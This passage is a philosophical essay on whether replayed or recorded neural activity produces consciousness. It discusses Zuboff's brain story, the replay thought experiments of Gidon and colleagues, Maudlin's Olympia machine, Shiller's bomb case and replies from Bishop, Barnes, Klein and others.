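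The Spoilars' own beliefs might then also come from scattered neuron firings, so they would have no reason to trust what they have learned about brains. Zuboff's second Spoilar concludes, "Unless Cassander is right, to some extent, then physiology reduces to absurdity."

The story gives a good reason to keep at least one of Cassander's conditions, but it doesn't show which. Someone could insist on the right timing and arrangement and still accept the cartridges. The question "how would the neurons know?" doesn't help us choose between the conditions, because a single neuron can't register the order in which the others fire either. As in Blackmon's case, an experience could depend on the system as a whole.

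Dennett and Hofstadter (1981), in their reflections on *The Story of a Brain*, point out how much information the cartridges must contain, comparing them to devices that could supply ten channels of realistic television during a strike, with no real events to film. But Zuboff's scientists study paid subjects to find out which patterns to use, so the information has an ordinary source. Dennett and Hofstadter also ask whether we could replace all books by printing the alphabet once. This is a good objection to letting each neuron fire only once, but it doesn't apply to a recording that keeps every firing in its place.

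The thousand-year project also shows that the number of sources doesn't matter. Billions of operators drive billions of neurons, each with a separate cartridge, and the neurons still don't affect one another, whereas simulated neurons do affect one another even when a single processor runs them all.

### A green light

Gidon, Aru and Larkum revisit the story in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), using hypothetical extensions of real laboratory techniques. They start from the hypothesis that neurons cause consciousness by firing action potentials, the brief electrical pulses they use as signals. After each step, they ask the reader whether to keep the hypothesis.

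In a thought experiment, a participant looks at a green light and presses a button when she consciously sees it, while experimenters record every action potential in her brain. Nobody can record a whole brain this way yet. The largest electrode array that Gidon and colleagues mention has 65,536 channels, while a brain has about 86 billion neurons. But researchers routinely record and trigger action potentials in single neurons. In experiments on a squid's giant synapse, replaying a recorded pulse into one cell produced almost exactly the original response in the next.

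The experimenters then manipulate the participant's brain in three steps:

1. They play the recording back into the same neurons, with all the synapses still working.
2. They use light to block the synapses, and play the recording again.
3. They cut out the visual cortex and play the recording into both pieces, first with the cortex left in place and then with it moved away.

The replay uses a voltage clamp, which injects whatever current is needed to hold a neuron at a chosen voltage. Suppose that during the recording neuron *a* fired and made neuron *b* fire. During the replay both fire at the same times, but the controller causes each firing separately. The pulse from *a* still travels along its axon, but the clamp on *b* overrides any effect it would have had. The participant's motor neurons also fire as before, so she presses the button.

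In the second step, the synapses contain modified receptors that stop working under light. This would normally disrupt the brain's activity, but the clamps keep every neuron firing on schedule. The connections to the spinal cord still work, so the participant presses the button again.

If the experience survives the removal of the visual cortex, it is hard to see why more cuts would end it. Enough cuts would leave single neurons scattered around the world, much as in Blackmon's case of the master computer.

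Gidon and colleagues leave the reader with a choice. Someone who answers "yes" throughout must accept that a scattered brain can be conscious. Someone who answers "no" at any point must give up the hypothesis that firing alone is responsible, and each place to stop has its own cost:

- Stopping at the replay means that identical firing can occur with or without the experience.
- Stopping when light blocks the synapses means that something in the synapses matters even though it no longer affects any neuron's firing.
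- Stopping at the cut requires an explanation of why a scalpel matters when blocking every synapse didn't.
- Stopping only when the cortex moves away makes distance important, which raises the question of whether a brain's size affects its consciousness.

Adding other processes to the hypothesis doesn't help, because the experimenters could, at least in principle, record and replay those too, including changes in calcium and activity in glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Gidon and colleagues see two assumptions that would avoid the conclusion that the scattered brain is conscious. One is that consciousness requires the brain's three-dimensional structure, and the other is that it requires cause and effect between the neurons. They ask whether there is a theoretical reason to add either assumption, other than to avoid the conclusion.

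The neuroscientist Anna Schapiro ran a poll on a similar case, in which you wave at yourself in a mirror for 30 seconds. The blog post *How much can we change the causality of the brain* reports that 70% of respondents thought you would still see yourself waving during a replay. The share fell to 28% when the synapses were blocked, 24% when the neurons were in laboratories around the world, and 11% when the laboratories also got the order wrong.

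The largest drop comes when the synapses stop working. But if the clamps override all other input, as Gidon and colleagues specify, the neurons had already stopped affecting one another. Some respondents may have imagined that the replay was added to the brain's normal activity.

### Where each view should deny experience

Integrated information theory should imply that there is no experience even at the first replay. The synapses are intact, but the clamps prevent any neuron from affecting another. If we replaced the signals from *a* to *b* with noise, *b* would fire exactly as before, so no integrated information would be lost. Blocking or cutting the synapses makes no further difference.

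Gidon and colleagues think that, according to field theories, the experience would continue until the surgery, provided the replay and the blocked synapses don't change the relevant field. That is a large assumption, because currents at synapses produce much of the electric field outside neurons. Moving the visual cortex away would certainly change the field.

McFadden has a reason to stop sooner, because his theory requires the field to influence the neurons' firing, and during the replay the clamps also override that influence.

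It is less clear whether functionalism allows for experience during a replay. Gidon and colleagues argue that a replay could reproduce the pattern of broadcasting that global workspace theory requires, so the theory itself does not rule out experience at any step. They argue much the same about Lamme's recurrent processing theory, since a replay can reproduce the firing that feedback normally causes.

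This argument treats broadcasting and feedback as patterns of firing, but functionalists define mental states by what they do. During the replay, the visual areas don't make information available to the rest of the brain, because the other areas would fire in the same way whatever the visual areas did. A functionalist should therefore deny that there is an experience at the first step. Even a functionalist who considers only inputs and outputs should deny it, because the participant would press the button even if the light were red. Gidon, Aru and Larkum later agreed in *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) that a replay changes the computation, because it removes every alternative to the recorded sequence.

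A functionalist already defines mental states partly by their causes and effects, so she isn't adding a causal requirement just to avoid the conclusion that scattered brains have experiences.

Anyone who thinks experience depends only on neural activity should accept that the experience occurs at every step. Gidon and colleagues give Francis Crick and Christof Koch's theory as an example, because if particular neurons produce experience by firing, their location shouldn't matter. According to Campero and colleagues, the idea behind such views is that consciousness should depend on what the brain actually does, not on what it could have done. But someone who accepts that scattered neurons can produce the experience has to explain why their timing still matters, or conclude, as the Spoilars do, that it doesn't.

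People who hold biological views of consciousness could disagree about when the experience ends. According to Gidon and colleagues, Searle could accept that the replay produces an experience if the causal powers that matter lie in pulses travelling along axons, since the replayed pulses do this too. If those powers lie in the synapses, he should deny that there is an experience once the light blocks the synapses.

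### Does the experience belong to the original run?

A functionalist who denies that there is an experience during the replay can say that the experience occurred earlier. Standish (2016) discusses a similar case, published by Bruno Marchal in 1988, in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*. Artificial neurons in a glass plate send one another light signals. Someone films them, cuts some of their connections and projects the film back onto the plate, so that the neurons respond as if they were still connected.

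Marchal argues that the plate now contributes nothing, so we can remove it and keep only the film. The light behind the film has no role either, so we can switch it off. That leaves a moving strip of film, and since motion is relative, an observer moving past a stationary strip should have the same effect. It would be absurd for the film's consciousness to depend on whether somebody walked past it.

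Standish replies that the experience belongs to the original computation, and that replaying the film doesn't create it again at a new time and place. This is consistent, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the neurons' activity is enough for experience. She can object to an earlier step in the argument, where Marchal removes the plate, because the neurons in it were still active.

Gidon and colleagues give a better argument that neurons driven by a recording could still produce an experience. A heart would still pump blood if its cells replayed their recorded activity, and a stomach would still digest food if its muscles and enzymes followed a recording. The researchers ask why a brain should be different.

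One answer is that a replay preserves only some of what an organ does. The driven heart pumps blood, but it no longer controls its own rhythm, because its cells don't respond to one another. Likewise, the driven brain still moves the participant's finger, but its visual areas no longer influence her decision to move it. A commenter on the blog post compares the replay to a record of someone playing music. The record produces sound, but nobody is playing an instrument. The comparison with the heart holds only if consciousness is more like the sound than the playing.

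### What the button press shows

The participant's button press is no evidence that she sees green during the replay, because the recording makes her finger move whether or not she has the experience. The blog post makes the same point about anything she says and about scans of her brain. If the light looked grey to her, or her experience vanished, she couldn't tell anyone, because every neuron involved in speaking would still follow the recording.

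She might not be able to tell anyone afterwards either. Memories seem to depend on changes in the strength of synapses, so the post argues that she couldn't form one while her synapses were blocked, and it would seem to her that she had blacked out.

In the first replay, her synapses still work, and the firing might strengthen some of them as the original firing did. She might then remember seeing the light. But the replay could have produced that memory without her experiencing anything, much as if someone had implanted a false one.

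The post asks in what sense something is an experience if it can't change us. This is a fair challenge, but a missing memory doesn't show that there was no experience. Patients given certain sedatives can talk during a medical procedure and later not remember it. The replay is more extreme because any experience would also not affect what the participant does at the time. But an event can still happen when something blocks its usual effects, as when someone shouts in a soundproof room.

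A functionalist can answer that experiences differ from shouts because having certain effects is part of what makes a state an experience, so the missing effects do show that the experience is absent. But this conclusion comes from her theory, and nothing the experimenters could observe would support it against a rival. The experiment can't settle whether firing or cause and effect matters, because the button press would be the same either way, although Gidon and colleagues call it a "plausible and decisive strategy" for finding out.

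Replaying a recording in only part of the brain would leave the rest free to respond. Electrodes in the visual cortex already allow some blind patients to see light and even colour. Gidon and colleagues suggest that if experience depends on cause and effect between neurons, stimulating too large an area could reduce the experience instead of improving it.

However, people might be unable to report that loss. If a replay drove only the visual cortex and reproduced its firing exactly, the participant would say she saw green, just as the patient with Doerig and colleagues' implant still says she hears the rain.

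This uncertainty would matter in animal experiments. If researchers recorded an animal's brain activity while it was in agony and later replayed it in the same brain, the animal might suffer again or might feel no more than it would under deep anaesthesia, and its cries would be the same either way.

### Why a simulated brain is a different case

It would be a mistake to reject conscious simulations just because a replay seems unconscious. The two cases preserve different things:

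| System | Do living neurons fire? | Does one neuron's state affect another's? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brain | Yes | Yes |
| Brain driven by a recording | Yes | No |
| Brain simulation on a processor | No | Yes, through the processor |
| Recording of a simulation | No | No |

An experimenter can distinguish the replay from a simulation by intervening, as with the tape and the processor in the two-unit network. Silencing neuron *a* during the replay doesn't stop neuron *b* from firing on schedule, but silencing it in a simulation might.

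Kanai and Ma make a similar distinction using a "trace player", which displays a network's stored outputs for one starting state and one series of inputs. The trace player fails their test even more obviously than a lookup table does, but a simulation on an ordinary computer might still pass.

Someone who rejects the replay because its neurons don't affect one another therefore needs a different reason to reject the simulation. In integrated information theory, for example, the clamps count against the replay, while the computer's clock and bottlenecks count against the simulation. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living neurons can reject the simulation and still accept the replay, while a functionalist can do the opposite.

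She can also distinguish a run that calculates each state of the simulated brain from a run on the same computer that copies the saved states back into memory. If the first run was conscious because of how the simulated neurons affected one another, that is no reason to think the second was conscious.

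## Can machinery that is never used make a difference to consciousness?

A functionalist can say that a replayed brain has no experience because its neurons would fire in the same way whatever else happened. But then whether the brain has an experience depends on how its neurons would have responded to events that never occur.

St Jules (2022), in *Consciousness, counterfactual robustness and absurdity*, describes the problem in terms of unused neurons. Suppose a neuron stays silent throughout an experience, and removing it would not change how any other neuron fires or what the person says. If consciousness depends on what the brain would have done in other circumstances, removing that neuron could still change or end the experience. St Jules asks whether torture would stop feeling bad if the victim's unused neurons disappeared while he went on screaming. Shiller commented that not firing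 is also something a neuron does, and St Jules replied that empty space could do it just as well.

### Olympia

The philosopher Tim Maudlin had already turned this worry into an argument against computational theories of consciousness. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), he asks how little physical activity a machine needs to carry out a given computation. He uses Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape, one place at a time, following rules that depend on their internal state.

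Klara is an ordinary machine of this kind. Suppose it runs a program that produces a toothache, according to some computational theory. Klara could consist of anything, but Maudlin pictures clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, in which a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. He then builds a much lazier machine, Olympia:

1. He notes which troughs Klara visits during the toothache and puts them in the order of its visits. If Klara returns to a trough, he adds another trough at the later place and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.
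2. He takes Klara away and sends a mechanical arm along the row. The arm fills the troughs that Klara would have filled, using a hose, and knocks open the drains of those that Klara would have emptied.
3. At each trough he places a copy of Klara in the state that Klara was in on reaching it. A block of wood between the gears stops the copy from moving.
4. He also gives each trough a float, which a latch holds at the water level that Klara found there. The arm releases the latch as it passes. If the level is the same as before, the float stays still. If not, the float moves and pulls a chain that unblocks the copy of Klara, which takes over while the arm stops.

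After step 2, the machine is much like the tape version of the two-unit network, because the arm makes the same changes whatever the troughs contain. After step 4, Olympia does what Klara would have done with any tape. Maudlin assigns Olympia the state of whichever copy is running or, while the arm is moving, the state that Klara had at that trough. By this definition, Olympia follows the whole program.

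But if the troughs start out as they did for Klara's toothache, no float moves and no copy runs. A toothache lasting a million steps would need about a million idle copies of Klara.

The tape machine can become a small Olympia too. Suppose someone adds a sensor that checks cells A and B before each new frame and, if their state is unexpected, starts a wired copy of the network from that state. If an experimenter forces A to 0 when the state is 11, the copy takes over and the next state is 11, as in the original network. If she leaves the machine alone, the tape produces every state and the copy never runs. Adding the copy can therefore let a recording pass the intervention test that it failed before.

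### Maudlin's contradiction

Maudlin argues that three claims can't all be true:

- **Sufficiency:** anything that carries out the right computation has the experience.
- **Necessity:** nothing has the experience unless it carries out some nontrivial computation.
- **Supervenience:** what a system experiences at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time.

The sufficiency claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the necessity claim implies that the arm alone doesn't, since it makes the same changes whatever it finds. But the physical activity is the same with or without the motionless copies, so the supervenience claim implies that either both machines have a toothache or neither does. Maudlin keeps the supervenience claim and concludes that carrying out a computation isn't enough for consciousness.

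One could object that the activity is different because different things would have happened if the troughs had been different. Maudlin answers that removing a few pins that the ball never touches in a pinball machine would change how other shots go, but this shot would still follow the same path for the same reasons.

He also shows that small changes can alter Olympia's alternatives. Someone could hang a sliver of metal between the gears of each copy, without touching them, so that the copy would jam as soon as it started. Or the chains could rust over many runs until they would snap if a float pulled them. A computationalist has to say that the toothache stops when the metal goes in, or on the run when the chains become too weak, though every moving part moves exactly as before.

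The same could happen in a brain. Suppose researchers record every neuron in a person's brain on two occasions and the firing matches perfectly, but in between someone has cut a synapse that played no part in the activity recorded either time. The researchers would naturally infer that the person had the same experience both times. According to Maudlin, a computationalist has to allow that the person might have been unconscious the second time.

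Maudlin argues against the idea that a pattern of possible responses is enough for consciousness, even when the parts that would produce those responses are doing nothing. His argument doesn't rely on the oddity of water troughs. He sees no reason to trust intuitions about which materials can be conscious, and he leaves open whether a silicon or hydraulic brain could be.

### A clamp that injects no current

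Olympia replaces Klara's activity with something simpler. In 2025, Gidon and colleagues described a way to keep the original activity and remove only the alternatives.

They simulated a visual system with two input nodes and five cortical neurons, *a* to *e*, each of which receives signals from three of the others. A green light turns on both input nodes, and all five neurons fire. A red light turns on only the node connected to *b*, so only *b* fires. The network stands in for whatever computation a functionalist thinks is conscious, so nobody needs to think that five neurons are conscious.

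The researchers recorded the five voltages under green light and played them back using simulated voltage clamps, as in their earlier thought experiment. The clamps inject current only when a voltage differs from the recording, so how much they do depends on the light:

| Light during the replay | Neurons that fire | Input that the clamps have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | All five | The missing input to *a* and *b* |
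| Red | All five | The missing input to *a* |
| Green | All five | None |

When the light is green, the neurons make one another fire just as they would without the clamps. But with the clamps on, they would have fired the same way under any other light. Gidon and colleagues call such a device a "counterfactual eraser". If the network's functional organisation consists of its responses to every possible input, the clamps have reduced it to one fixed sequence. A functionalist should then say that the experience changes or disappears, although the clamps haven't injected any current.

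In a living brain, the clamps would have to act even under green light, because neurons are noisy. Gidon and colleagues say that the clamps would replace the present noise with the recorded noise. The clamps would therefore go unused only in a system that repeats itself exactly, as a simulation can. Computational functionalists still face the problem, because they think such a simulation could be conscious.

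Gidon and colleagues compare their device to one in a 1969 thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones has decided to commit an immoral act, and a device in his brain will make him do it if he changes his mind. He goes ahead by himself, so the device never intervenes. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Responsibility might depend on Jones's reasons in a way that experience doesn't, so the example may not show that an unused device makes no difference to experience.

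Together, Olympia and the idle clamps separate two things that normally occur together:

| System | Does one part's activity help to produce another's during the run? | Would changing the first part change the second? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brain | Yes | Yes |
| Brain forced to follow a recording | No | No |
| Brain with idle clamps | Yes | No |
| Olympia | No | Yes |

The interventionist test answers the question in the last column. That was enough to distinguish a recording from a running program because they differ in both columns, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks consciousness depends on what the parts actually do to one another.

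### A bomb that never explodes

In *Bomb Threats for Functionalists*, Shiller raises a similar problem without attaching anything to the brain. A person stands next to a bomb that has a high chance of exploding each millisecond, whatever she does. By luck, it never explodes. If the chance were one half each millisecond, her chance of surviving for a second would be about one in 10^301.

Whatever state her brain is in, it is therefore much more likely to turn to vapour next than to enter the state that would normally follow. If her functional organisation consists of the probabilities of going from one state to another, she no longer has the organisation of a normal person. But it seems obvious that she is still conscious.

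According to the blog post *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"*, Shiller finds it hard to state a rule that would support the natural reply that the bomb isn't part of her. We can't ignore all outside forces, because brains depend on some of them, such as pressure. If we ignore only abnormal forces, whether she is conscious could depend on what happens to other people or happened to her ancestors. If we ignore only destructive ones, Shiller can replace the bomb with a magnetic device that would probably disrupt her visual cortex but happens to stay off. He also imagines tiny bombs at her synapses, which are harder to dismiss as part of the surroundings.

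The post suggests that functionalists should look at the causes operating in her brain, not at what would probably have happened. It notes that people stay conscious while driving or in combat, where many things could easily have changed what their brains did next. This is good evidence about the bomb beside her, but weaker evidence about the bombs at her synapses, because nobody has experienced anything like them.

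A functionalist who takes this advice can still deny that a forced replay is conscious, because its neurons don't make one another fire. She can also say that idle clamps and unexploded bombs don't make a system any less conscious.

Someone who thinks unused machinery makes no difference to consciousness can't be a computational functionalist in the usual sense, because whether a machine is running a program depends partly on how it would handle inputs that never arrive. She also can't use Chalmers's reply to Putnam's argument that a rock implements every finite automaton, because that reply relies on transitions that never occur. St Jules worries that ordinary matter might then contain a pattern of activity that matches a brain's. A litre of water has at least 10^25 atoms, all interacting, while a human brain produces at most 10^14 neural firings in a second.

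Shiller answered that the states someone would have to pick out in a wall would probably be arbitrary. The blog post adds that the causes at work in a wall differ in many ways from those in a laptop running Microsoft Word. Both points are plausible, but a functionalist still has to say which differences matter.

### Deleting the branches that a program never takes

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that unused alternatives make no difference to consciousness. Suppose that a robot looks at a red square and keeps reporting its colour, and that its program gives it an experience of red. Bishop goes through the program's choices one at a time, deleting a branch that the program doesn't take and replacing the choice with a fixed step. By the end, the robot follows a fixed sequence of steps, but at every stage it has gone through the same states and made the same reports.

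If the final robot has lost its experience, the cause must be the deletion of code that never ran. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that the final robot has the same experience as the original. But the final robot follows a fixed sequence of states, and with Putnam's labels, any object can be described as following that sequence. So if the original robot is conscious, everything is, which Bishop takes as a reason to reject functionalism.

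Chalmers objected that the final robot, unlike the people in his own fading qualia argument, no longer responds to its input. Bishop replied by imagining a fault that leaves the original robot's image memory permanently showing a red square. The robot would report red whatever was in front of it, but its program would run as before, so its experience should stay the same, as in a hallucination.

This reply shows only that a system can lose its sensitivity to the outside world without losing its experience. Gidon and colleagues make the same point with the example of glasses that turn everything green but leave the brain's computation intact. Unlike the final robot, the robot with the faulty camera still has internal states that depend on one another.

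Bishop's deletions also remove more than unused code. Suppose a program for the two-unit network contains this instruction:

if A is 1, set B to 0; otherwise, set B to 1

If A is 1 at that step, Bishop's method leaves only "set B to 0". The processor no longer needs to read A, so A's value no longer helps to produce B's value. Once he has done this at every step, the program is just the tape.

A functionalist who cares about actual causes can therefore say that the robot loses its experience because it stops reading its own states, not because it loses alternatives. If Bishop deleted only what follows "otherwise" and kept the test, the processor would still read A, and the functionalist could accept that the experience remains. But the resulting program wouldn't be a fixed sequence, so this version of the argument wouldn't show that a rock has the experience too.

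### Barnes and Klein on which parts must be at work

*The Causal History of Computational Activity* (Barnes 1991), a reply to Maudlin, argues that a machine is computing only if its input is an active cause of what it does. The water in Olympia's troughs doesn't make the arm do anything. So Olympia isn't carrying out the computation, and a computational theory doesn't imply that it has a toothache.

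Barnes has to give up the idea that a machine carries out a computation whenever it would respond correctly in every case. That seems a minor concession, since few people would have thought that Olympia's arm was computing anything. But Barnes's condition is too easy to meet if it concerns only the input. An engineer could add a catch at each trough that stops the arm unless the float is at the expected level. The water would then help cause every movement, while the arm did the same simple job and the copies of Klara stayed idle. Barnes would need to add that the input must act through parts that play the roles the program describes.

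In *Dispositional Implementation Solves the Superfluous Structure Problem* (2008), the philosopher Colin Klein argues that a system computes when its active material exercises dispositions that come from the material's own intrinsic properties. On this account, the motionless copies of Klara add nothing to the computation, so jamming them doesn't change what Olympia is computing. A system can also run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them. Similarly, *Conscious Computations* argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations.

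Klein's account handles idle clamps well. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although the foam would prevent it from breaking. Likewise, clamped neurons are still disposed to respond to one another, although the clamps would prevent them from responding differently.

Removing a disposition is hard to distinguish from preventing its exercise. Shiller doubts that there is always a fact about which has happened, and the bombs at the synapses are a hard case because they are inside the brain. Klein also has to explain why being able to handle a single sequence isn't enough, since a tape can do that. He can answer that the construction that makes a logic gate turn a 1 into a 0 would also have made it turn a 0 into a 1, whereas a frame of the tape has no such disposition.

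### Must the parts that carry the alternatives be active?

Kanai and Ma accept that Olympia is a problem for simple forms of computationalism, but they still require a simulation that shares a brain's organisation to respond as the brain would to other inputs and interventions, and to have internal physical processes that support those responses. One way to exclude Olympia is to read this requirement strictly, so that the components that would produce those other responses must also be active in producing the system's present state. Olympia fails this test because the arm produces the present state, while the blocked copies would produce the other responses. The wired network passes because the circuit that flips A's signal would have flipped the opposite signal too.

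A processor that calculates B with a logic gate passes for the same reason. The case is less clear if the processor looks up B's next value in a table. It reads only one entry at each step, and the other entries hold the alternatives. Whether a simulation is conscious might therefore depend on whether the programmer used arithmetic or a table, even if every simulated neuron has its own memory cell and affects the others. Chalmers, who allowed a look-up table to do his demon's job, would presumably find this hard to accept.

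The rule doesn't settle the case of the idle clamps either. If the clamps are part of the system, the system can no longer behave differently and, by the rule, should lose the experience. If they aren't, the neurons satisfy the rule, but its defender must then say where the system ends, which Shiller's bombs make difficult.

An ordinary silent neuron is a harder test. When the light is red in the five-neuron network, *b* fires and sends signals to *c*, *d* and *e*, but the signals are too weak to make them fire. Neuron *a* receives no signal.

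If being active means firing, only *b* counts, even though the silence of the other four neurons distinguishes the network's response to red from its response to green. If a neuron can also be active by responding to a signal without firing, then *c*, *d* and *e* count as well, but *a* still doesn't. Yet *a* is clearly part of the network's organisation, because if it had fired too, *c*, *d* and *e* would have fired.

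A defender of the rule could follow Shiller and count *a*'s silence as a contribution, since *c*, *d* and *e* stay silent partly because *a* does. But then the water in Olympia's troughs also contributes, by keeping the floats still, and the copies of Klara contribute by not interfering with the arm. Olympia would satisfy a rule that counted every contribution of this kind.

She could instead judge activity over a longer period. A neuron that is silent for a few milliseconds may fire several times during a one-second experience, while the copies of Klara stay still throughout. This would include many more of the brain's neurons, but the answer would depend on how long a period we choose, and it would still exclude a neuron that stays silent for the whole period. She could accept that such a neuron makes no difference to the experience, but then she would have to leave out part of the organisation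 that Kanai and Ma's definition was meant to capture.

According to integrated information theory, a silent neuron can contribute to consciousness. Gidon and colleagues explain that a brain could have a high Φ even if all its neurons were silent, provided they could still affect one another. They also think the idle clamps would greatly reduce Φ, because Φ depends on what the system can do from each of its possible states. This is consistent with the theory, whose supporters reject Maudlin's claim that experience depends only on present activity. But they have to accept that cutting a synapse that isn't in use could change what someone feels, and that she might never be able to report the change.
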